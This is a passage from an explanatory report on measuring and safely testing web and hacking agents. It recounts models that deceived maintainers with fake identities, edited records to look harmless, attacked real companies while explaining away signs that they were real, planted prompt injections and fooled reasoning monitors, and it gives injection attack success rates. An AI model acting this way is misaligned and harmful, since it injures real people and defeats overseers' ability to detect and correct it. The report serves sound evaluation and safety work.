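| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

If Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were equally likely to overstep, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. That calculation assumes the runs were independent, but one agent left accounts and other material online that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions were also part of a single line of activity by one Mythos 5 agent.

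That agent tried to get malicious code into a publicly used open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and propose changes to it. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity.

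It also sent messages and files, some of them harmful, directly to real people. An agent planted text meant to make other AI systems run malicious code, a form of prompt injection. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge.

The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public suspected it was malicious and opened it only in an isolated environment. UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being careful.

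The agents used internet access that the testers had given them, and the institute stresses that none broke out of its test environment. Any test on the live web requires internet access, so a secure sandbox around the agent's own computer would not have prevented these actions.

UK AISI names several causes. The challenge was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt made it look impossible to solve without going beyond the task. This may have pushed the agents towards more extreme methods, but some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed for the intended solution. The institute also admits that it judged open internet access acceptable for earlier, weaker models and did not review that decision quickly enough.

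The unsanctioned actions took place between 25 and 28 July. The institute had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. It discovered the actions when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and it stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. It later reviewed about 40,000 older transcripts for cases it had missed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

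### Telling the model that the target is real

In its first report, the institute could not say whether Mythos 5 had attacked real people because it mistook them for part of the exercise. On 23 October, the institute and Anthropic published separate analyses of the model's behaviour.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a study for the institute, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the original test as a simulation and ran Mythos 5 in it again. The model often wrote in its reasoning that the people it was targeting were simulated. This was true in the simulation, but the reasons it gave did not support the conclusion.

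Telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not lower the attack rate, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). The model also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other developers, though the problems were especially prominent in Mythos 5.

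If the model attacked only because it thought the target was a simulation, it should have attacked less often after learning that the target was real. The result suggests that "this is a simulation" was often an excuse for the attack rather than its cause. The replays don't prove this, because a model can read that a target is real and still treat the statement as part of the exercise. But the model's answers to direct questions make a simple misunderstanding less likely.

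Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of a fault in the model even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Dismissing every such run would have excluded much of the evidence about Mythos 5.

Both UK AISI and Anthropic found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, and newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree about why the newer models did so. Better training could explain the improvement, but the newer models also said more often that they were being tested. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, its good results may not carry over to real websites.

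### Tests that were online by mistake

By the time of the London incident, Anthropic had already found break-ins in its own hacking tests. It began looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a search of 141,006 runs found three incidents. On 9 September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth, which the first search had missed.

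In all four, the prompt told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access. This was wrong. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the tests had left the machines online. The prompts also set no limits on where the model could search for the hidden data. The incidents involved four different models:

- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems in January after it was unable to abort its task.
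- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had a similar name to its fictional target. It did so in four separate runs, and each time recognised that the company was real but carried on. It downloaded user data and deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, where it was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model then used stolen credentials to get into a security company's database.
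- An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's systems and stopped when it concluded that they were real.

In July, Anthropic considered the first three incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because the models had received false information about their environment. Anthropic was also cautiously optimistic because its newest model had stopped without being told to.

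Six weeks later, Anthropic revised this explanation. It wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" on the basis of what Claude had said. Its researchers had restarted the models from various points in the recorded runs and changed the evidence they saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real changed Mythos 5's behaviour little, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other instances of Mythos 5, shown the same outputs without the history of the run, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

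Anthropic now blames two faults in the models. The first is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. The second is recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even if this could cause harm. The restarts also weakened the hopeful part of the July account, which was the research model's decision to stop its attack. The model continued the attack in most restarts, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

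In September, Anthropic said that its models had not hidden evidence or tried to coordinate with other agents in any of these four incidents. That assessment did not cover the London test, where Mythos 5 edited its past activity to look harmless and an agent left messages for others. The same model behaved worse in a different test, so its record in one set of tests was a poor guide to the worst it would do in another.

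Most of these accounts come from the organisations that ran the tests, and Anthropic also made the models involved in its account. Anthropic has signed an agreement giving METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, access to transcripts and employees for an investigation.

### What hacking tests can show about browsing

The Philadelphia run is the clearest example of ordinary browsing. The London test and Anthropic's four earlier incidents took place in hacking tests, with the models' usual cyber safeguards off. In a hacking test, the agent is assigned to attack something, and the tester measures how far it gets. Anthropic thinks the behaviour in its four incidents is unlikely to arise in ordinary use, because an agent doing an everyday task, such as finding the cheapest bus, isn't assigned to attack anything, and because released models have more safeguards.

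The hacking runs were also much longer than a typical browsing test. Each run in Anthropic's four incidents took about 10 to 34 hours of active work, while WebVoyager stops an agent after 15 steps. A longer run gives an agent more time to get stuck and try something else. The nine Mythos 5 runs out of 43 therefore can't be used to estimate how often a shopping or travel agent would overstep.

Hacking tests are more informative about what an agent does when the permitted route fails. An agent facing a seemingly impossible hacking challenge can report failure or look for a way around it, as can an agent that meets a paywall. Anthropic's October report describes milder cases of agents looking for a way around. The tests also show that a model can see signs that it is affecting real people and explain them away, which would matter just as much on a booking site.

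The false tip shows that an agent can affect real people without being told to attack anything, even if it isn't an especially capable model. It doesn't show how often this happens, because that would require knowing how many runs reached a page with a similar form and what the agent did there. It is also weak evidence of how Haiku 4.5 would behave in a hacking test, where its instructions would be entirely different.

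### Which causes do the incidents share?

| | False police tip | London hacking test | Anthropic's four hacking incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in the task | Rules did not exclude forms | No rule against deceiving people; some prompts faulty | No limits on where to search |
| Internet access | Intended | Intended | Left open by mistake |
| Model behaviour | Invented a sighting | Deceived and targeted real people | Ignored, misread or accepted signs that targets were real |
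| Delay | 81 days until the police knew | About three days until detection | Up to about seven months until detection |

Only Anthropic's four hacking incidents depended on an error in the environment. Anthropic believes they would not have happened if the tests had been offline as intended. In the other two cases the internet connection was deliberate, so correcting the set-up would not have helped. Set-up errors don't seem to be rare. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that a later review found other sandbox set-up errors that models had used, although none led to a break-in elsewhere.

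Every case involved a gap in the written rules, but better rules would probably have helped more in some cases than in others. A ban on submitting forms might well have prevented the false tip. In Anthropic's restarts, Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when it saw clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Better rules seem less likely to have helped with Mythos 5, which kept attacking after being told that the target was real. However, telling a model that a target is real differs from forbidding it to contact that target, so this result doesn't show that Mythos 5 would have ignored an explicit ban.

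Task design can't be the whole explanation, because models behaved differently under similar conditions. Five of the seven models in the London test took no unsanctioned actions, though they had only 44 runs between them and so had fewer chances than Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

When an unsanctioned action is detected late, more can follow. In London, later agents could use accounts that an earlier one had left behind. Unusual network traffic triggered the alert there, but the same monitoring would probably have missed the false tip, because submitting a form looks like normal browsing.

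Testers also can't rely on the people affected to notice. The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them, and neither of the two companies that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had detected the break-ins.

A large search after the event may also miss less severe cases. For its September assessment, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as severe as the four hacking cases. A false tip to the police would not have met that standard.

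Reading the model's reasoning alone isn't a reliable check. Anthropic tested monitors that look for reckless behaviour in what a model writes as it works, and found that they would have missed Mythos 5's malicious package. The model repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, and the monitors accepted this too, much as some judges of browsing runs accept an agent's false report that it has finished the task.

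## How is it measured whether a web agent stays within its permission?

An agent can finish a task and still do things the user never allowed. Suppose a user asks for the cheapest bus ticket from Leeds to Glasgow, and the booking form requires a phone number. One agent invents a number, leaves a pre-ticked box for travel insurance ticked and reaches the confirmation page. Another stops to ask for the number. The first agent scores higher on success rate, and WebJudge would probably pass its run too. In a battle, a voter would see a finished booking next to an unfinished one, and might not notice the insurance or realise the number was false.

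A count of broken rules has the opposite weakness, since an agent that does nothing breaks none. Testers need a measure that requires the agent to both complete the task and follow the rules.

### Counting only successes that keep to the rules

Levy, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *ST-WebAgentBench*, proposed such a measure and called it Completion under Policy (CuP). Let Cₜ be 1 if the agent completes task t and 0 if it doesn't, and let Vₜ be the number of rule violations during the run. Over T tasks,

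CuP = (1/T) Σ Cₜ · 1[Vₜ = 0],

where the last factor is 1 if there were no violations and 0 otherwise. An agent that completes six tasks out of ten but breaks a rule in three of those six has a completion rate of 60% and a CuP of 30%. A more careful agent that completes only four, all within the rules, scores 40% on both and comes out ahead on CuP.

The benchmark has 375 tasks in three sandboxed business applications for managing software projects, an online shop and customer records. Each task comes with one or more rules, 3,057 in total. Some rules require the agent to ask before an irreversible step, such as deleting a customer's record. Others forbid it from inventing data, opening parts of the system that the task doesn't need, or following a user request that conflicts with company policy. The agents received the rules again with every page, so missing instructions don't explain the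 violations.

Levy and colleagues tested three agents, all using GPT-4o. On average the agents completed 24.3% of the tasks, but only 15.0% without breaking a rule:

| Agent | Completed | Completed within the rules | Share of completions within the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentWorkflowMemory | 34% | 20% | 59% |
| WorkArena-Legacy | 26% | 15% | 58% |
| WebVoyager | 12.8% | 10.3% | 80% |
| Average | 24.3% | 15.0% | 62% |

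WebVoyager looks the most careful in the last column, but Levy and colleagues attribute this to its seldom getting far enough in a task for the rules to apply. Missing consent and unrequested or invented input, the two faults of the first agent in the bus example, accounted for about 70% of all violations. CuP also fell from 18.2% on tasks with one rule to 7.1% on tasks with five or more, while plain completion hardly changed. Some decline is unavoidable, because each extra rule is another that an agent can break.

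These agents are now far out of date, and the figures overstate how well they would do for a real user. Each agent had three attempts at a task and needed to succeed only once. Agents completed only 2% to 5% of tasks within the rules on all three attempts. The simulated user also approved every request for consent, so the test measures whether an agent asks for consent but not whether it accepts a refusal.

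CuP doesn't distinguish a run that fails harmlessly from one that fails after deleting the wrong record, because both score 0. Levy and colleagues therefore also report violations separately for each kind of rule.

### Acting beyond what the user authorised

Users rarely attach a list of rules to a request, so an agent usually has to work out the limits from the request itself. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, an October study by researchers at Northeastern, Carnegie Mellon and the University of North Carolina, measured how often agents go beyond them. They define the limits of each task in an "authorization contract" with three parts:

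A = (I, C, O).

I is the user's instruction, C lists what counts as completing the task, and O lists actions the instruction doesn't authorise. In one task, the user asks the agent to find the cause of a programming error and lets it consult a forum. O includes posting on the forum from the user's account. One agent posted a reply that included sensitive code, then reported the correct fix. That run completed the task but exceeded the agent's authority. A model judge records the two results separately.

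The definition doesn't require harm. If a user asks an agent to suggest emails for deletion and it deletes a few itself, it has overstepped, even if the emails were only adverts.

Zhang and colleagues started from 44 documented cases in which an agent had overstepped its permission. They added 242 variants that changed the setting, the stakes or the pressure to overstep, for example by making the permitted route take more steps than a forbidden shortcut. The resulting 286 tasks cover ten areas, including travel, shopping and finance. The sandbox leaves the unauthorised action possible, and a simulated user replies only when the agent contacts them.

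Four models attempted each of the 286 tasks at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest rate, 10.5%, at high effort in OpenAI's harness, and GLM 5.3 had the highest, 26.6%, with the same effort and harness. For some models, the rate also depended on the harness. GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authority in 18.9% of runs in Anthropic's harness and about 14% in each of the other two.

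Agents overstepped their permission about as often when they completed the task (19.1% of runs) as when they didn't (about 20%, judging by the published totals). CuP would have recorded the runs where they overstepped without completing the task as ordinary failures.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the rate under different conditions:

| Condition | Rate | Compared with | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
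| Low reasoning effort | 19.3% | High reasoning effort | 19.1% |
| Overstepping causes no direct harm | 20.8% | Overstepping causes direct harm | 17.9% |
| Ordinary pressure | 23.5% | Malicious instruction | 17.6% |
| Agent didn't consult the user before finishing | 21.6% | Agent consulted the user | 14.0% |

Only the last two differences are statistically clear. The result for ordinary pressure is more surprising, since most safety tests focus on attacks. Developers train models to resist malicious instructions, which may explain the gap. An inconvenient form or a vague request contains nothing suspicious for a model to detect.

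Agents consulted the user in 31.8% of runs. Claude Sonnet 5 did so most often (45.6%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash least often (8.3%). After adjustment for model, harness, effort and type of task, the odds of overstepping were 40% lower in runs where the agent asked. Agents may ask more often when the limit is easy to notice, so this doesn't prove that asking prevents oversteps. The simulated user also refused every unauthorised proposal, while a real person who gets many such questions may start approving them without reading them.

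Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authority in one. That probably overstates the everyday risk, because they built the tasks from cases that had already gone wrong and put some form of pressure into each. But the measurement may also miss some oversteps, because the judge looks only for the actions listed in O. With such a list, a judge would have counted the Philadelphia agent's false police tip only if somebody had thought to include it beforehand.

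### Instructions planted in web pages

An agent on the open web reads text written by strangers, including reviews, comments and adverts. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in such text, and the agent follows it as if it came from the user. In the September 2026 system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic points out that the attacker doesn't need to pick a victim. One email sent to a thousand inboxes can reach every agent that summarises them, and a planted review can reach every agent that opens the page. Anthropic also notes in an article on defences that browser agents are especially exposed because they can fill in forms, click buttons and download files. An ordinary sandbox contains no such attacks unless the tester adds them.

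The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. The rate depends heavily on how hard the attacker tries, so a test with only fixed attacks can make a vulnerable agent look safe. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of pages with and without injected text, includes a method that runs the agent and rewrites the attack based on its response. Fixed attacks succeeded on only 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, while adapted attacks succeeded on 30.66% with Claude Sonnet 5, 65.23% with GPT-5.5 and up to 95.41% with the weakest model. The rates were lower when the attacker wanted a state-changing action.

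A defence can also fail by treating harmless content as an attack. *BrowseSafe++* used 16 models as detectors, and even leading ones often flagged pages that contained no attack. An agent that avoids planted reviews by refusing to read ordinary ones as well is not much use for shopping.

The number of attempts matters too. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

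1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Anthropic reports results for Claude Fable 5.1 on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, which covers coding, tool use and control of a computer's screen but has no separate browsing category. Attacks succeeded in 5 of 7,124 runs (0.07%). The formula gives 1.0% for 15 attempts, which matches the published figure. Most successes came in the screen-control tasks, which are the closest to browsing, and the rate there was 4.1% after 15 attempts. Over the whole benchmark, the lowest rate for another developer's model was 9.2%, for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and most others were between 24% and 53%.

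These scores reflect the whole product and not just Fable 5.1, because in 23% of the runs a safety filter passed the request to the older Claude Opus 4.8, which answered instead. The attacks come from public competitions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes one in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Some attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%.

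Figures for browsing itself are scarcer. VentureBeat compared the safety documents of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta in mid-2026 and found that only Anthropic had published a browser test. It used 129 environments, and attackers hijacked Claude Opus 4.8 about 31% of the time before safeguards. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that by late July the rate for Claude Opus 5 was zero across 129 scenarios. The two figures may not be directly comparable, since the zero applies to the model inside Anthropic's own software. In an earlier Anthropic browser test, safeguards cut the attackers' success rate against the much older Claude Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%.

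The word "solved" in the headline is an overstatement. Anthropic explains in the September system card that its browser attacks came from tests against Claude Opus 4.7 and still succeed against newer models without additional safeguards. Attacks developed against the newest model might do better. OpenAI has also said that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

Outside tests of finished products are less reassuring. For *Voluntary Servitude* (2026), from November, researchers put a manipulated review page on their own web domain and asked four browser agents for a recommendation, 20 times per attack. An attack counted as successful if the agent chose the attacker's listing.

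| Browser agent | New attack | Conventional injection |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Edge with Copilot | 100% | 20% |
| Perplexity's Comet | 60% | 0% |
| OpenAI's Codex browser | 20% | 0% |

The two attacks worked equally well on the fourth agent, Brave's assistant. A tester who had tried only the conventional attack might have concluded that Comet and Codex were immune. However, the test used a single page, and the attacks sought only a bad recommendation. The *BrowseSafe++* results suggest that attackers would succeed less often if they wanted the agent to buy something.

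### Sandboxes and agents that notice a test

Most of these measurements come from sandboxes, which leave out part of what makes permission difficult. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that invented services can't reproduce every unwritten norm or informal permission of a real organisation, and that their results may not apply to browser agents. Their runs ended after 35 turns or about five minutes, so they don't show what an agent does after an hour of failed attempts.

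Agents may also behave differently when they suspect a test. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that the models showed significant awareness of being evaluated and significant reasoning about how they would be graded. This can bias a measured rate in either direction, because an agent may follow the rules more carefully for a grader than it would for a user, or take more risks if it believes the people it is dealing with are invented. It may also use that belief as an excuse, as Mythos 5 seems to have done in the London hacking test. A more realistic sandbox reduces both effects but doesn't show how large they were.

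Records of real use avoid some of this problem. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found the model working around safety filters or faulty permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. The model sometimes overstated what the user had authorised. The figure covers only one company's employees and the behaviour that the monitoring caught.

### No harm in 300 runs

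Behaviour this rare would almost never appear in a test of ordinary size. If an agent causes harm with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, a tester can set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

By the statistical rule of three, an agent that completes one pass through the 300 tasks of Online-Mind2Web without harming anyone could still cause harm in about 1% of runs. At that rate, a million runs would include about 10,000 harmful ones.

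| Runs without harm | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 129 | 2.3% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The zeros for Comet and Codex came from 20 trials each, so conventional injections could still succeed about one time in seven on the same page. Opus 5's zero came from 129 scenarios, so attacks could still succeed in about 2% of similar ones. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) reports that none of 140 multi-step attacks on browser agents succeeded, and gives an upper limit of 2.60% for the success rate. The rule of three gives 3/140, or 2.1%. The published figure is higher because it is the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval, which uses about 3.7 instead of 3.

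The rule assumes that the runs are independent and resemble the agent's future work. If the harm depends on reaching a particular kind of page, ten runs on each of 30 tasks give less evidence than one run on each of 300 tasks. The rule also assumes that the tester notices every harm. If the judge catches only a share d of the harmful runs, the bound rises to 3/(dn). With 300 runs and a judge that catches 80%, the bound is 1.25%. With a perfect judge, a single harmful run among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

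Comparing two agents' rates of harm takes far more runs than setting an upper limit on one agent's rate. If one agent causes harm in 1% of its runs and another in 0.5%, a tester needs about 4,700 runs of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or almost 16 passes through Online-Mind2Web per agent.

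## How can consequential actions be tested without harming anyone?

Many people want web agents to buy, book, apply and post for them, but testing this on a live site involves people who never agreed to take part. Suppose an agent is asked to apply for a job at a small company with an invented person's CV. If it succeeds, somebody at the company reads the application and may offer the invented person an interview. Comparing how often two agents cause harm could take thousands of such applications.

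Testers can protect the company in several ways, but most of them leave part of the task untested.

### Stopping before submission

The simplest safeguard is a read-only task, such as finding a job vacancy and listing its requirements. This tests whether the agent can search and filter, but not whether it would enter the right employment dates or attach the right file when applying. The agent can also still press "Apply", even though the task doesn't ask it to.

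Alternatively, the tester can tell the agent to fill in the form and stop before sending it. This protects the company only if the agent obeys, and agents have submitted forms when they shouldn't have, as Anthropic reported in October. Even an obedient agent can send data by accident, because a long application may save each page when the agent presses "Next", and some harnesses, such as LoWAgent's, fill in and submit a form in one action.

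A test that ends before submission also can't show whether the agent would have submitted. *ClawBench*, a benchmark from April 2026, examined 26 failed runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6. In seven of them, the agent almost finished but never pressed the final button, although it had been told to complete the task. These runs could have passed if the test had ended before that step.

### Blocking the final request

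*ClawBench* lets the agent press the button but stops the result from reaching the site. Its 153 tasks cover 144 live websites and include purchases, bookings and job applications. A job application goes as follows:

1. A person completes the application in the same browser set-up and identifies the request that submits it. The tester records the request's web address, its type and the fields it must contain.
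2. The agent starts with a fresh browser, a new email address, a fake credit card, and the CV and personal details of an invented person.
3. It works on the real site, where it may have to open an account. A browser extension and a monitoring program watch everything the browser sends.
4. When a request matches the recorded description, the software saves its contents and blocks it before it reaches the site.
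5. A model judge compares the run and the saved request with the person's, then passes or fails the agent.

When people carried out all 153 tasks, the software blocked the final request every time and never blocked ordinary navigation by mistake.

The saved request shows what the company would have received, which is better evidence than a screenshot of a filled-in form. *ClawBench*'s public leaderboard uses saved requests to score a second set of 130 tasks, with separate scores for whether the agent sent the final request and whether its contents were right. An early entry sent the final request in 63 tasks, but the judge confirmed the contents in only 24 of them. If the requests had not been blocked, up to 39 wrong orders, bookings or other submissions could have gone to real sites.

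### What the block misses

The block recognises one request on one site, but agents sometimes switch sites. Some moved from Uber Eats to DoorDash or SkipTheDishes, where a block written for Uber Eats would probably not recognise the order. *ClawBench* gives conflicting accounts of an agent that left the property site Zillow. In one, the agent submitted nothing. In another, it sent a contact message on the second site instead of a rental application, and that message could have reached a real landlord.

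The benchmark's developers checked for such leaks in 1,224 runs by eight models. They classified 177,687 other requests of the types that can change something on a server. Almost all were for advertising, tracking or loading pages. Another 464 contained words such as "submit", "checkout" or "payment", and the developers checked these by hand and found that none had an irreversible effect. This suggests that the agents placed no orders, but the check could have missed messages sent through contact forms, which may not contain any of those words.

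About 1,200 of the requests (0.7%) involved logging in or similar steps. The block lets these through, and agents sometimes open new accounts, so a site can be left with fake customer accounts.

The block can also interfere with the test. One of Sonnet's seven near misses was on the cosmetics shop Soko Glam. The checkout page sent a preliminary request with empty address fields, and the software treated it as the final one. The run ended after 173 seconds, while the agent was typing a street address. *ClawBench* presents this as an agent failing to commit to the last step, but the block may have ended the run.

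Everything after the final click remains untested. The tester can't find out how the agent would respond if the site rejected a phone number, or whether the agent would apply twice if the confirmation page was slow. The benchmark also leaves out tasks that require a phone code, an identity check or several irreversible steps.

The test also does not measure restraint, because the instructions give the agent full permission to use the fictional person's data and forbid it to ask for confirmation. On the charity site Make-A-Wish, one agent made up a phone number and still passed.

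A stricter version could instead block every state-changing request that the person's run didn't need. That would stop most stray messages, but it would probably also break some pages when an agent took a different but legitimate route.

### Results on ClawBench

| Model | Tasks passed (of 153) | Success rate | Median browser actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51 | 33.3% | 61 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 40 | 26.1% | 37 |
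| GLM-5 | 37 | 24.2% | 61 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 29 | 19.0% | 60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 | 18.3% | 63 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 | 9.8% | 39 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 6.5% | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 5 | 3.3% | 16 |

All eight models ran in the same harness, OpenClaw, and newer models have since replaced them. Sixty-eight of the tasks were not solved by any of the eight. Job search was among the hardest categories. Haiku 4.5 completed one of the eight job search tasks, and the other five models with detailed results completed none.

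These scores reflect both ability and willingness to do the task. GPT-5.4 scored 92.8% on the read-only tasks of Online-Mind2Web but passed 6.5% of the tasks here. In its typical run, the browser sent no requests. It usually gave up or declined before it reached the website, so its score is weak evidence of how well it fills in forms.

The judge is also a weak point. The eight models together passed 215 runs, but the software blocked a final request in only 111 runs, so at least 104 passes depend on the judge's reading of the run. The judge's rules allow a pass without a blocked request, for example when an agent does everything correctly up to a phone check.

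*ClawBench* reports that the judge agreed with a human reviewer on 93.5% of Sonnet's runs and 85.0% of GPT-5.4's. The reviewer passed 13 of GPT-5.4's runs and the judge passed 10, but they disagreed on 23, so they can't have passed any of the same runs. The 85.0% figure is weak evidence that the judge is accurate, because a judge that failed every run would have agreed with the reviewer 91.5% of the time.

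### Refundable orders and willing sites

Some tests need the action to go through. A tester can buy something refundable and send it back, which tests every step up to the confirmation email. But the shop still has to pack the goods and handle the return, and it can't sell the item in the meantime. Cancelling a hotel booking costs the hotel less, unless it has already turned another guest away. Withdrawing a job application doesn't give the recruiter back the time spent reading it.

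A company that agrees to take part can create a vacancy that only test agents see and delete the applications afterwards. The tester can check the company's records, as in a sandbox, and see how the agent handles errors and confirmations. This is the only way to complete an entire application on a real site without deceiving anyone. However, asking 144 companies for permission would take a long time, and those that agree are probably friendlier to agents than most. They may also let the test agents past their bot defences.

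### Controls during the run

A list of allowed sites, enforced by the network and not just by the prompt, would stop an agent from going to another company's site. Such lists are awkward to write, because a job site may send applicants to a separate application system. They also don't prevent harm on the listed sites. In the London hacking test, GitHub might well have been on such a list, since the agents needed internet access to download tools.

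With human approval, the harness pauses before a consequential action and shows a reviewer what the agent is about to send. For the job application, the reviewer can compare the form with the CV. This shows how good the agent's work is but not what it would have done alone. Approval also becomes less reliable as the reviewer tires, and nobody reviews an action that the harness doesn't recognise as consequential.

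Live monitoring has to be able to block an action as well as report it, because one click sends an application and an alert a minute later is too late. When the monitor that Anthropic built in August 2026 detects an attempt to break out of a test environment, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It also reacts when a model unexpectedly gains internet access. Like the general monitoring in London, it would probably have missed the false police tip, so a monitor for browsing needs information about what each task allows.

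If a test action does get past the safeguards, the tester has to tell the people affected, ideally before they act on it, for example by scheduling a job interview. After the London test, UK AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and to notify the users the agents had contacted.

Testers must find the cases before they can notify anyone affected. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the fourth of Anthropic's hacking incidents was discovered only because staff were preparing transcripts for METR in August. *ClawBench* records every request the browser sends, so a tester could list every site that received something and check it the same day.

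### What changed in 2026

UK AISI no longer gives agents in its hacking tests internet access by default. Staff must justify access for each test, and the institute is adding the detailed network controls it already used in its other evaluations. It is also introducing checks that each task has a permitted solution, and monitoring that can block actions during a run.

Anthropic briefly paused its own hacking tests and resumed them with the new monitor. It also asked outside organisations that test its unreleased models without the usual cyber safeguards to follow new rules:

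- The test runs in a closed environment without internet access unless it really needs a connection, and the tester verifies this every time.
- The prompt sets limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", and not as claims about the environment. A false claim of this kind was part of Anthropic's own four incidents.
- The tester confirms beforehand that the task can be solved, since agents often look for other routes when it can't.
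- A monitor that knows the limits watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends any run that exceeds them.

These rules cover hacking tests, while Anthropic's October suspension of live internet access covers all its internal evaluations. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) describes the suspension as applying to internal evaluations, so it doesn't stop customers' agents from using the web.

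Neither organisation seems to have reversed its policy by early December 2026. On 23 October, Anthropic still described open internet access as something the institute used to allow by default.

### The site owner's side

Even a well-protected test puts load on somebody else's website, though a single study adds little. Sonnet's typical *ClawBench* run sent 710 requests, slightly fewer than a person's 777, and the whole experiment came to about eight or nine runs per site. But a reliable comparison of two agents' rates of harm could take about 9,400 runs, or about 65 per site, and a popular benchmark has many users who each add to the load.

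The false records that tests create may matter more than the server load. A fake applicant makes a vacancy look more popular than it is, and abandoned baskets can mislead a shop about demand. A small company would notice these effects sooner than a large one like Amazon.

Many sites' terms of use also restrict automated visitors or fake accounts. GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions in the London test had violated its terms. *ClawBench* tells researchers to respect website policies and not to use the benchmark to get around bot defences. This conflicts with its instructions for the judge, under which an agent facing a CAPTCHA should try to solve it and fails if it can't.

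Site owners have had less success in court. In March 2026, a US court temporarily barred Perplexity's shopping agent from Amazon, according to PYMNTS's *Appeals Court Overturns Ban on Perplexity AI Shopping Agents on Amazon* (2026). On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban. Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot* reports that the judges thought Amazon was unlikely to prove that the agent had "accessed" its servers in violation of computer hacking laws. The judges said the ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

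Amazon then asked the full court to reconsider the ruling and called the agent "uniquely reckless" (Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

The ruling's central point is that the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site through the agent. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) concludes that no statute now lets retailers and publishers bar such traffic. That seems too strong, because the decision is about a temporary ban and doesn't settle the case.

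The ruling offers testers little protection because it concerns an agent that shops for a real customer, and a test agent with an invented identity has no customer. If the person directing an agent is the one who accesses the site, then in a test that person is the tester. Even if the access is legal, the company hasn't agreed to read fake applications.

### Should live tests of these actions continue?

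The first argument for ending these tests is the lack of consent. The recruiter gets no benefit from the test and can't opt out of it. The London test also showed how much can depend on the people affected being careful. Replicas and generated sites let agents submit anything without involving anyone else.

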